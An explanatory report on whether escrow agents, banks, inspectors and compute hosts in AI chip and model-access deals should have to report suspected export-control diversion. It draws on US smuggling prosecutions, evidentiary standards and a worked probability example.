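# Reporting duties of escrow agents, banks and monitors in AI compute and model-access deals

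## The deals, the intermediaries and the kinds of duty

Companies that train or run large AI models need processing power, usually called compute, which comes from specialised chips. The leading designers of those chips are American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of the most advanced chips since October 2022. It restricts them because, according to its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the chips could be used for military intelligence and to develop weapons of mass destruction.

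An order can run to tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so buyer and seller seldom manage it between themselves. A bank lends part of the price. An escrow agent, a neutral holder of money, goods or code, keeps the deposit until the parties meet the agreed conditions. An inspector confirms the machines have arrived, a data-centre operator houses them, and a reseller may rent out their capacity. Buyers, sellers and governments rely on these third parties, or trusted intermediaries, and each intermediary sees a part of the deal that the others do not.

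A bank may notice that a stranger is paying off a loan, or an inspector may find half the server racks empty. The kind of intermediary, the kind of deal and the country determine whether it must report this, to whom, and how sure it must be first. US banks have filed confidential reports on suspicious customers for decades, but an inspector or escrow agent may have little guidance beyond its contract.

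### Sales, rentals and access to models

In a sale, the chips usually travel inside servers. A manufacturer sells to a distributor or a system integrator (a firm that assembles and installs computer systems), a freight forwarder arranges the transport, and the buyer puts the machines into a data centre. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says traders and integrators in Singapore buy servers there and ship them on. The firm that pays the manufacturer may therefore not end up with the machines. Hendrichs also says that if a borrower cannot tell lenders when the chips will arrive, "the financing waits". GZERO Media reports that Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to accept inspections in person, though it often leaves the checks to local sales staff.

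A rental works differently because the chips stay where they are. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. BIS used to advise that this was a service outside its rules because the provider shipped nothing to the user. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* explains that a data centre outside the United States could lawfully rent computing power to Chinese technology firms until BIS issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

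The main intermediaries in a rental are the host, which runs the data centre, and the reseller, which takes capacity in bulk and rents it out in smaller amounts. One company may do both. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes giving such compute providers four jobs in AI regulation: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules.

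Model access is the right to use a model that someone else trained. Most customers get it through the provider's service: they send requests, the model returns answers, and the provider can log the traffic and close the account. A customer may instead receive a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that define it. The provider then can't see how the customer uses the model unless the contract gives it a way to do so. A cloud platform may stand between provider and customer, an outside evaluator may test the model, and an escrow agent may hold a copy of the weights for release if, for example, the provider goes out of business. BIS added an export control on certain model weights to its rules in January 2025 but never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Most of the limits on these deals therefore come from contracts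 and general rules on forbidden uses.

### What an export licence covers

A licence is BIS's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient, often on conditions. Whether a seller needs one generally depends on the item, the destination country, the user and the intended use, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single country, and they continue to apply throughout the hardware's life. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) warns hosts outside the United States that they may face liability for restricted chips that a tenant or subtenant has brought into the building.

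Location matters because a server in Shanghai is accessible to Chinese users but not to American inspectors. A Chinese company can, however, set up a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur and take delivery there, so BIS also looks at who owns the buyer. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* stresses that this holds even if the recipient is in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia. Since 19 November 2026, most shipments to Malaysia have needed a licence anyway, with an exclusion for certain US-headquartered recipients (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026).

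### Diversion and misuse

Diversion is the movement of controlled chips, or of the computing power they supply, to a user or place that the authorisation does not cover. Suppose BIS licenses a shipment to a Malaysian-owned company for its site in Johor, and servers with the same serial numbers later turn up in Shanghai. Their location is enough to establish diversion, whatever they are being used for. It would also be diversion if the servers had stayed in Johor but the buyer had turned out to belong to a company in Shenzhen.

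Diversion can still be hard to catch. Company registers can list stand-ins for the real owners, and US prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers. Purpose can also matter, because the November 2026 rule has a narrow exclusion for computing power that serves only a commercial recommender system, the software that picks what a shopper or viewer sees next. But an outsider can usually check who owns a company, or where a server is, without knowing anything about AI.

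Misuse is the use of compute or a model for a purpose that law or contract forbids, and it can occur even when the user is entitled to access. For example, an engineering firm with no owners in a restricted country might rent a hundred servers to train a model of airflow at very high speeds. The model might help to design a civilian spacecraft, or it might go to a hypersonic missile programme in a country under a US arms embargo. BIS names hypersonic missiles among the weapons that its chip controls are meant to hinder. The firm, the hardware, the invoices and the address are the same in both cases. To tell the two uses apart, the host would have to find out who is paying the customer or examine the customer's data and code, which customers expect it not to do.

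Banks, escrow agents and inspectors routinely handle documents that show ownership and location. Evidence of purpose, if there is any, lies in what a host or model provider can observe, and even then someone repairing software and someone attacking it can send the same request. A duty to report diversion would therefore fall on different parties from a duty to report misuse and require a different degree of judgement, even where one contract covers both.

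### Five duties, and permission to report

An intermediary in these deals can have any one of at least five separate obligations without having the others. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says data centers "are not the police" but also calls them national security "first responders". Neither phrase distinguishes between these obligations.

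The bluntest duty is to refuse to take part. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, transport, forward or "otherwise service" a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. "Finance" plainly covers the bank, and "store" covers the host. An escrow agent or an inspector would probably have to fall under "otherwise service", which fits them less clearly. Every verb on the list describes taking part in the deal, so the provision doesn't require anyone to report it. A lender that learns of a smuggling plan, turns down the loan and tells no one has complied with this provision, though other laws may require more.

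A duty to inquire applies earlier, when the intermediary has only a red flag, which is a fact that should make a reasonable party suspect a violation. Under the EAR, knowledge includes an awareness that a violation is highly probable, so a party can't protect itself by not asking. The November 2026 rule goes further for suppliers. BIS presumes that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre will not share information about how it checks its customers, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Licence conditions can also pass the duty to inquire down the supply chain. Under the January policy on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), the final recipient must carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. These checks establish who a customer is, who owns it and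 what it will do with the product.

A record-keeping duty leaves it to the authority to ask for information, whereas a reporting duty requires the intermediary to send it unprompted. BIS, for example, expects an exporter to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's KYC checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An investigator may not subpoena those records until years later, if ever, and needs some reason to look at that exporter before doing so.

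Reports can go to the other party or to an authority, and the duty's purpose depends on which one receives them. An inspector who counts 140 servers where the contract promises 200 may have to tell the client, or the lender whose collateral is missing, to protect them from being cheated. If the other party is the smuggler, the same report would warn it, and US law forbids banks to tell customers about the suspicious activity reports they file. Some notices between the parties explain the law rather than disclose evidence. Under the November 2026 rule, for example, an exporter must tell the recipient that certain later changes of use will need BIS's authorisation.

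Reports to an authority may be routine or triggered by suspicion. Sellers that ship to US-headquartered companies in Malaysia without a licence must report to BIS every month, whether or not they suspect anything, and list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and the quantity. A bank files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) only if somebody at the bank decides that a transaction looks wrong. With routine reports, the intermediary does not have to make that decision, but BIS has to find the bad deals among the good ones, and a false entry looks the same as a true one. The harder policy question is whether escrow agents, inspectors and hosts should have to report on suspicion.

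Permission to report is weaker than any duty to report. If the inspector that found 60 servers missing has a duty to tell BIS, staying silent is a breach and can bring a penalty. If it only has permission, it can stay silent without breaking any rule. A strict confidentiality clause in its contract may leave it unsure whether it even has permission, since the client could sue. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from liability for making a report, but it doesn't oblige anyone to make one. Morrison Foerster finds that recent enforcement has raised official expectations that intermediaries will "recognize, raise, and potentially report suspicious activity". A prudent company will take these expectations seriously, but they include reporting only as a possibility and don't amount to a duty.

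### An invented deal

The following deal and its parties are invented. A four-month-old Malaysian data-centre company agrees to buy 200 AI servers from an American manufacturer for $60 million and install them at a site in Johor. The manufacturer obtains a licence from BIS, relying on the buyer's statement that Malaysian investors own the company and that its customers will come from Southeast Asia. The buyer pays a deposit of $12 million to an escrow agent, which will release it to the manufacturer once an inspector certifies that the servers are installed and running. A bank lends the other $48 million, with the servers as security. A reseller then rents out the capacity.

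The price comes to $300,000 a server. GZERO Media values the 74 servers in a Taiwanese smuggling case at roughly $40 million, or about $540,000 each, so the servers in this deal would be an older generation. If each holds eight Nvidia H100 chips, the deal's 200 servers contain 1,600 chips. That is above the November 2026 rule's threshold for renting to Chinese companies, which TechCrunch calculates as about 750 such chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The site could still look ordinary, because at roughly ten kilowatts a server it would draw two megawatts, and BIS advises additional scrutiny for data centres of ten megawatts or more.

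| Intermediary | Part in the deal | Fact it would see first |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Lends $48 million against the servers | The borrower's age and declared owners, in the loan application |
| Escrow agent | Holds the $12 million deposit | The name and country of the account that sends the deposit |
| Inspector | Certifies installation in Johor | Whether the servers, serial numbers and power supply match the paperwork |
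| Reseller | Rents out the capacity | Who signs up, from where, and for how many servers |

None of these facts proves much alone. New companies often buy servers, and a deposit from Hong Kong may come from an honest investor. The bank can observe the deal for the longest time, because it sees the declared owners before the sale and the repayments for years afterwards. Morrison Foerster lists two warning signs for lenders that could arise here: a newly formed company that makes very large cross-border payments soon after a change in the rules, and money from a payer with no apparent connection to the listed user of the goods.

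The escrow agent can observe the deal for a much shorter time. It has real power over the deal while it holds the $12 million, but loses that power on the day it accepts the inspector's certificate. The reseller signs up its customers only after that. If one customer takes 120 of the 200 servers and runs them day and night for two months, the reseller can guess that the customer is training a model. It would have to ask whom the model is for and what it will do, and it would have no evidence beyond the customer's answer.

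## What counts as evidence of diversion, and how strong it must be

The US smuggling prosecutions of 2025 and 2026 show what banks, inspectors and carriers could have noticed in real deals, and when. Most of the facts come from indictments and criminal complaints, whose accusations no jury has tested. But a Houston businessman, his company and a broker who handled servers made by Super Micro Computer have pleaded guilty. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China unlawfully (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

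### Payments that did not fit the paperwork

In a Texas case called Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court documents summarised in the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The charges allege that he and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China to help fund the scheme. The department also announced the seizure of more than $50 million worth of chips, a separate sum.

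Hao Global's bank could see those transfers. Since the money helped to pay for the scheme, at least some of it probably arrived before the chips left. But an American firm that sells lawfully to a Chinese customer also gets paid from China, so the transfers are weak evidence of diversion until someone compares them with the shipping papers. Those papers allegedly misdescribed both the goods and their recipients, but a bank that only moves the money may never see them.

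The department has charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in connection with the scheme. It alleges that Gong's workers took the Nvidia labels off chips in US warehouses and relabelled them with the name of a fake company, SANDKYAN, and that the export papers listed them as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to direct them not to say that the goods were going to China. If so, the inspectors, who were working for the people moving the chips, may have held the best evidence in the case before the chips left the country.

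In the Janford Realtor case, the telling fact was the buyer's line of business. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes Janford as a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal. Prosecutors allege that four people used it to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and that the group received over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The US Attorney called the arrangement "a round peg in a square hole", according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports that Janford sent $2 million to the company of one defendant who supplied chips. Janford's bank could therefore have seen an estate agency with no property sales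 receiving money from China and paying it to an electronics firm, and carriers could see Janford's name on the shipment.

Both the name and the business were visible before any chips left. The supplier could see them too, but he is one of the accused. A smuggler can also easily remove this kind of warning sign. FOX 13 reports that one defendant tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty". Maruccia writes that 50 H200 chips reached China, but the Justice Department says that law enforcement stopped that export and that the completed shipments contained 400 of the older A100 chips.

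ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, is the clearest example of a payer mismatch. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* summarises a complaint alleging that ALX made at least 21 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia, none of which paid for the goods. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. ALX's bank knew who was paying, and the carriers and customs authorities knew who was supposed to receive the chips. Neither fact was remarkable alone, and investigators found the mismatch by combining them. The $1 million arrived eleven months before the December 2024 shipment that the complaint singles out, so a bank with access to the export papers could have noticed the mismatch before that shipment.

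The most recent of these cases concerns Earthmade Computer, also in the Los Angeles area. Its owner, Greg Lui, faces charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of hardware to China, and the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) sets out the indictment's allegations. In 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. Its bank could see that the money came from shipping companies, not from the companies that would be expected to run the servers. The American manufacturers were less able to detect the diversion, because Lui and his associates had allegedly given them false documents about where the products were going, as NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports.

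One Earthmade order was for 27 servers, at a total of about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The indictment alleges that soon afterwards, one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China. That email is far stronger evidence of diversion than any bank transfer, but it came too late for the official to stop the shipment.

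### Servers that passed inspection

The largest case concerns inspections rather than payments. Prosecutors accuse three people of selling servers to Chinese buyers through a Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls Company-1. The three are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Company-1 posed as the user, and a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources who identify Company-1 as OBON Corp. of Bangkok and Alibaba as one of the final customers. Quartz (2026) notes that US authorities have not publicly accused either company.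 Alibaba denies any dealings with OBON or Super Micro.

Press reports give different sums because they count different things. The $2.5 billion in many headlines is the value of everything Company-1 bought from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department gives a figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States went to China. Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company* reports the two figures separately. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, puts the April and May shipments at $150 million. The Justice Department's figure is safer to use because it comes from the office that brought the charges.

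Super Micro's compliance staff became concerned as Company-1's orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of machines already in China. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports an allegation that a company auditor who should have attended an inspection was elsewhere.

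Some of the same dummies were allegedly reused for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them, and prosecutors say the two used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including obstruction of justice, as The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant, as Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states, and its chief executive says the accused men deceived the company.

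The inspectors in this case came too late to stop the shipments they were checking. The logistics company saw the servers go into unmarked boxes after they had left the United States but before they reached China. Before the first shipment, a lender or an auditor could easily have asked the landlords named on the false leases, if those landlords existed, whether Company-1 was their tenant. New York banks handled payments for the servers, but Company-1 was both the named buyer and the purchaser on the orders, so the payments may have matched the paperwork.

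### Red flags before shipment

The EAR contain a general checklist of red flags that is much older than the chip controls. It includes a product that does not suit the buyer's business, a freight forwarder named as the final destination, and a customer who is reluctant to say what the goods are for. Janford would have matched the first of these, and ALX the second. BIS's May 2025 guidance on diversion added warnings specific to advanced chips. They include:

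- a customer with no record of receiving such chips before the controls of October 2022
- a buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent may be in China or another country under a US arms embargo
- a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space to run what it has ordered.

Super Micro's false leases would have been meant to settle the last of these concerns. The EAR checklist advises exporters to ask questions when they find a red flag. If the answers leave them worried, it advises them either to stay out of the deal or to submit the information to BIS, for example in a licence application. An exporter can therefore follow the checklist by declining the deal without telling BIS why.

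Nvidia has responded to criticism of its customer checks by saying that a start-up's plan to grow in a friendly country is not a red flag. That is reasonable, since every cloud company starts out new, and Malaysia and Thailand have good reasons to want data centres. A seller that treated being new and having ambitious plans as signs of smuggling would turn away many honest customers, and would still miss smugglers who buy established companies.

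But weak evidence can still be useful. A fact's strength as evidence depends on how much more often it appears in diverted deals than in honest ones, and prosecutions don't reveal this. Several smugglers allegedly had strange payers or implausible businesses, but the cases don't show how common these features are among honest buyers, who aren't prosecuted. The cases also leave out smugglers who haven't been caught, and who may well have tidier paperwork.

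### Knowledge, suspicion and wilful blindness

The law uses words, not percentages, to describe how sure a party must be. The most demanding standard is actual knowledge, which the EAR describe as positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur. In the invented deal for 200 servers in Johor, the escrow agent would have actual knowledge if the buyer's director wrote that the machines were going on to Shanghai. An outsider seldom receives such a message before delivery.

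Under the EAR's wider definition, knowledge of a circumstance also includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS or a court can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards or deliberately avoids facts. The regulations treat "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of "knowledge", so these milder-sounding phrases don't set a lower standard.

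Suppose the buyer's $12 million deposit comes from a trading firm in Hong Kong that appears nowhere in the licence application. When the escrow agent asks about the firm, the buyer says it is an investor but refuses to name its owners. The inspector then reports that the building in Johor has enough power for only 20 servers, not 200. An agent with all this information and no innocent explanation for it is probably aware of a high probability of diversion. If the agent then releases the money, it could violate General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on servicing a deal while knowing of a violation. An agent that knows only about the deposit probably lacks the knowledge the ban requires.

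"Reason to suspect" is a lower standard, taken from bank reporting. A US bank must report certain transactions if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve crime. "Reason to suspect" is an objective test, so a bank can break the rule even if none of its staff suspected anything, when the facts it had would have made a reasonable banker suspicious. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a money-laundering case, the English Court of Appeal held that a person suspects something if they think there is a more than fanciful possibility that it is true. That decision does not bind US banks, but it illustrates how low the standard for suspicion can be.

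The Hong Kong deposit might well meet the reporting standard for banks. A firm with no declared part in the deal has paid a fifth of the price and will not disclose its owners. However, the bank lending the other $48 million may not know this, because the deposit goes to the escrow agent's account, possibly at another bank. The escrow agent does know, but the standard does not generally apply to escrow agents.

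Courts treat a wilfully blind person as if they had actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. An escrow agent would meet both conditions if it thought the servers were probably going to China and told the inspector to leave the power readings out of the certificate. An agent that forgot to ask for the readings would only be careless, which is not enough.

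The EAR's definition of knowledge is broader than the Supreme Court's test. Under the EAR, an agent that is aware of a high probability of diversion has knowledge even if it took no steps to avoid the truth, though the government can use such steps to prove awareness. For criminal penalties for export violations, prosecutors must also show that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

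### What one flag is worth, and what two are worth

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, can put rough numbers on these standards. The figures here are invented. Suppose that 2% of large server deals are diverted, and that someone other than the listed buyer or user pays in 60% of diverted deals and 5% of honest ones.

Out of 10,000 deals, 200 are diverted and 9,800 are honest. The payer mismatch appears in 120 of the diverted deals and 490 of the honest ones, which makes 610 in total. The probability that a deal with a mismatch is diverted is therefore 120/610, or about 20%. As a formula:

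(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.197

The figure is lower than many people expect because honest deals outnumber diverted ones by 49 to 1. Although the mismatch is twelve times as common in diverted deals, it produces many false alarms even if only a small share of honest deals show it.

Suppose a second flag, that the site does not have enough power for the servers, is present in 50% of diverted deals and 2% of honest ones. Suppose also that within each group it is independent of the payer mismatch, meaning that deals with and without a mismatch are equally likely to lack power. Of the 120 diverted deals with a mismatch, 60 also lack power. Of the 490 honest deals with a mismatch, about 10 do. The probability of diversion for a deal with both flags is therefore 60 out of roughly 70, or about 86%.

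The result of that calculation depends heavily on the flags being independent, but real flags often have a common cause. An honest young company could have both flags if it took its deposit from a foreign investor and ordered its servers before the electricity company had finished connecting the site. Nvidia's reply describes this kind of start-up.

Suppose such companies are common enough that 20% of honest deals with a payer mismatch also lack power, instead of 2%. Then 98 honest deals have both flags, compared with the same 60 diverted ones, and the probability of diversion falls from 86% to 38%. In the extreme case, the second flag just repeats the first. If a bank counts "the payer is in Hong Kong" and "the payer is not the buyer" as two warnings when both describe one transfer, it may feel more certain, but the probability should stay at about 20%.

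The probability of diversion also depends on how common diversion is, which nobody outside the smuggling business knows. If only 0.2% of deals are diverted, two independent flags raise the probability that a given deal is diverted to about 38%. If 10% are, the same two flags raise it to about 97%. A lender that serves long-established American cloud companies should therefore draw a weaker conclusion from an odd payment than a lender that serves new trading firms in a transshipment port would from the same payment.

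The same method shows how much a clean inspection should lower the probability of diversion. Suppose that in the deal with two independent flags, where the probability was 86%, an inspector later certifies that all 200 servers are in Johor. If the inspector only counts boxes and reads labels, honest buyers might pass 98% of the time and smugglers with dummy servers 70% of the time. The certificate then lowers the probability only to about 81%, so an escrow agent that releases $12 million because of it has learned almost nothing about whether the servers are there. If the inspector switches the machines on and checks what they can do, and smugglers pass only 5% of the time, the probability falls to about 24%.

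The two flags may be visible to different parties. In the invented deal, the escrow agent sees who is paying and the inspector sees the power supply. On these figures, the agent alone would put the probability of diversion at 20% and the inspector alone at 34%. Neither would call that a high probability. They would reach 86% only by sharing what they know, which a confidentiality clause may forbid. ALX's bank and carriers were in a similar position.

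### Matching the duty to the probability

No statute defines "suspicion" or "high probability" as a percentage, so matching percentages to these terms is a matter of judgement. The table gives one set of matches that seems reasonable for the invented figures.

| Evidence | Probability of diversion | Deals affected per 10,000 | Duty it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 200 diverted, 9,800 honest | Keep records and make routine reports |
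| Payer mismatch | 20% | 120 diverted, 490 honest | Inquire, and report in confidence if the answers do not explain it |
| Both flags, with a common innocent cause | 38% | 60 diverted, 98 honest | Report in confidence and hold the money where the contract allows |
| Both flags, independent | 86% | 60 diverted, 10 honest | Refuse to go on, and report |

An honest customer that is refused may lose its site, its financing and its place in the queue for chips. A confidential report does much less harm, provided that the authority investigates before acting and does not leak it. It therefore makes sense to require a report at a lower probability of diversion than a refusal. US export law does roughly the opposite for intermediaries other than banks, since General Prohibition 10 requires them to refuse but not to report.

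When there is only one flag, an intermediary should usually ask the buyer about it before filing a report, because most mismatches will have an ordinary explanation, such as a parent company that pays its subsidiary's bills. If the buyer can prove this, the probability of diversion drops well below 20% and nobody needs to file a report. But asking also shows a smuggler which part of the story needs work. An intermediary can reduce that risk by checking a public register or calling a landlord before it asks the buyer.

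A low threshold produces many mistaken reports. On these figures, if intermediaries reported every payer mismatch, an authority would receive 610 reports, of which 120 would concern diverted deals, and another 80 diverted deals would go unreported. If they waited for two independent flags, it would receive about 70 reports, of which 60 would be correct, but 140 diverted deals would go unreported. The better threshold depends on how many investigators the authority has and how much harm a missed shipment would do. An office that can investigate only 70 deals a year might do better with the higher threshold.

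Waiting for actual knowledge would be worse than either. In the Earthmade case, the plainest evidence was an email that allegedly said 27 servers had already gone to China. A reporting duty that began with that email would have helped prosecutors, but too late to keep the servers out of China. If the purpose is to stop diversion, the threshold has to be low enough for weaker evidence to trigger a report while someone can still hold the money or the goods.

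## Should intermediaries have to report? The argument and its objections

A low reporting threshold is useful only if intermediaries have a duty to report, and most of those outside banking don't. Lawyers and economists have argued for forty years about whether accountants, underwriters and banks should have to police their clients, and the case for a reporting duty in AI deals draws heavily on that debate.

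### Gatekeepers and informers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used that word for private parties that can disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, and asked when the law should penalise them for failing to refuse. An accountant is a gatekeeper because a company can't easily sell shares to the public without a signature on its accounts. He set four conditions for such a penalty to work:

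- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever other options the wrongdoer has.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The argument so far concerns an intermediary's refusal to service a deal. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* notes that Kraakman contrasted gatekeepers with whistleblowers. General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on servicing a deal while knowing of a violation, makes intermediaries gatekeepers in his sense because it requires them to refuse. A reporting duty would make them informers, and a report can be useful even if refusal would achieve nothing. If the buyer in the invented Johor deal could replace its escrow agent within a day, the agent's refusal would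 barely delay a smuggler, but its report could still reach BIS before the servers left.

Gadinis and Mangels (2016), in *Collaborative Gatekeepers*, argued for reporting. Most financial laws hold a firm liable if it knowingly or negligently takes part in a client's fraud, so the firm can protect itself by not learning too much. Anti-money-laundering law instead requires the firm to report suspicions. Suspicions arise early, when the firm has less invested in the client, and even a firm that sees only part of the client's business can form them. A compliance department can also spot suspicious activity without relying on the employee whose career depends on keeping the client. Gadinis adds that an authority can combine several partial reports and promise anonymity to those who file them.

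*Governing Through the Cloud* applies the idea to computing power. It proposes four jobs for compute providers, which it treats as distinct from reporting, and compares them with how airlines keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding. It also points out that some laws already require compute providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material, so a reporting duty would not be new to the industry.

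### The argument in five premises

Applied to AI deals, the argument runs as follows.

1. Diversion or misuse does serious harm.
2. Penalties on wrongdoers alone deter too little of it.
3. Intermediaries see evidence that the authority lacks.
4. A report leads to useful action.
5. The duty costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all five premises are true of a given kind of intermediary, the law should require it to report. The premises may well hold for banks but not for inspectors, or for diversion but not for misuse. Kraakman did not need anything like the fourth premise, because a gatekeeper acts by refusing, while an informer depends on somebody else to act.

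### How much smuggling there is, and how much it matters

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China, so the published totals are estimates. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS modelled two routes: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and cloud companies set up as fronts that buy in bulk. It ran the model many times with different guesses about the number of fronts and the size of their orders. In the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

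Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. It estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate blends two calculations. One starts from alleged diversions in indictments and press investigations and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle.

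Epoch AI's median for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch AI took its seller calculation and some inputs from CNAS.

The largest uncertainty is what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its low end is 10%, and its high end is 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%. By Epoch AI's figures, about nine-tenths of the alleged volume comes from two companies' purchases, those in the Super Micro prosecution and those of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the roughly 136,000 chips it imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. The missing chips are suspicious, but the gap doesn't prove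 that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counts only what it can document. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a search of Chinese procurement contracts dated between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. In the September analysis that followed, C4ADS (2026) found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These numbers are far smaller than the modelled ones, but they are a minimum, drawn from records that the parties didn't bother to hide.

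Whether the chips do serious harm is a separate question. Most of the institutions that C4ADS identified have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. Costello (2026) reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, and found that the military was still acquiring restricted Nvidia chips years after the controls began. The Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) argues that Beijing wants to control every layer of AI technology, partly to strengthen its military. CNAS notes that of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025, just two were trained on Chinese chips. This shows how much Chinese developers rely on foreign chips, though they could have bought many of them lawfully.

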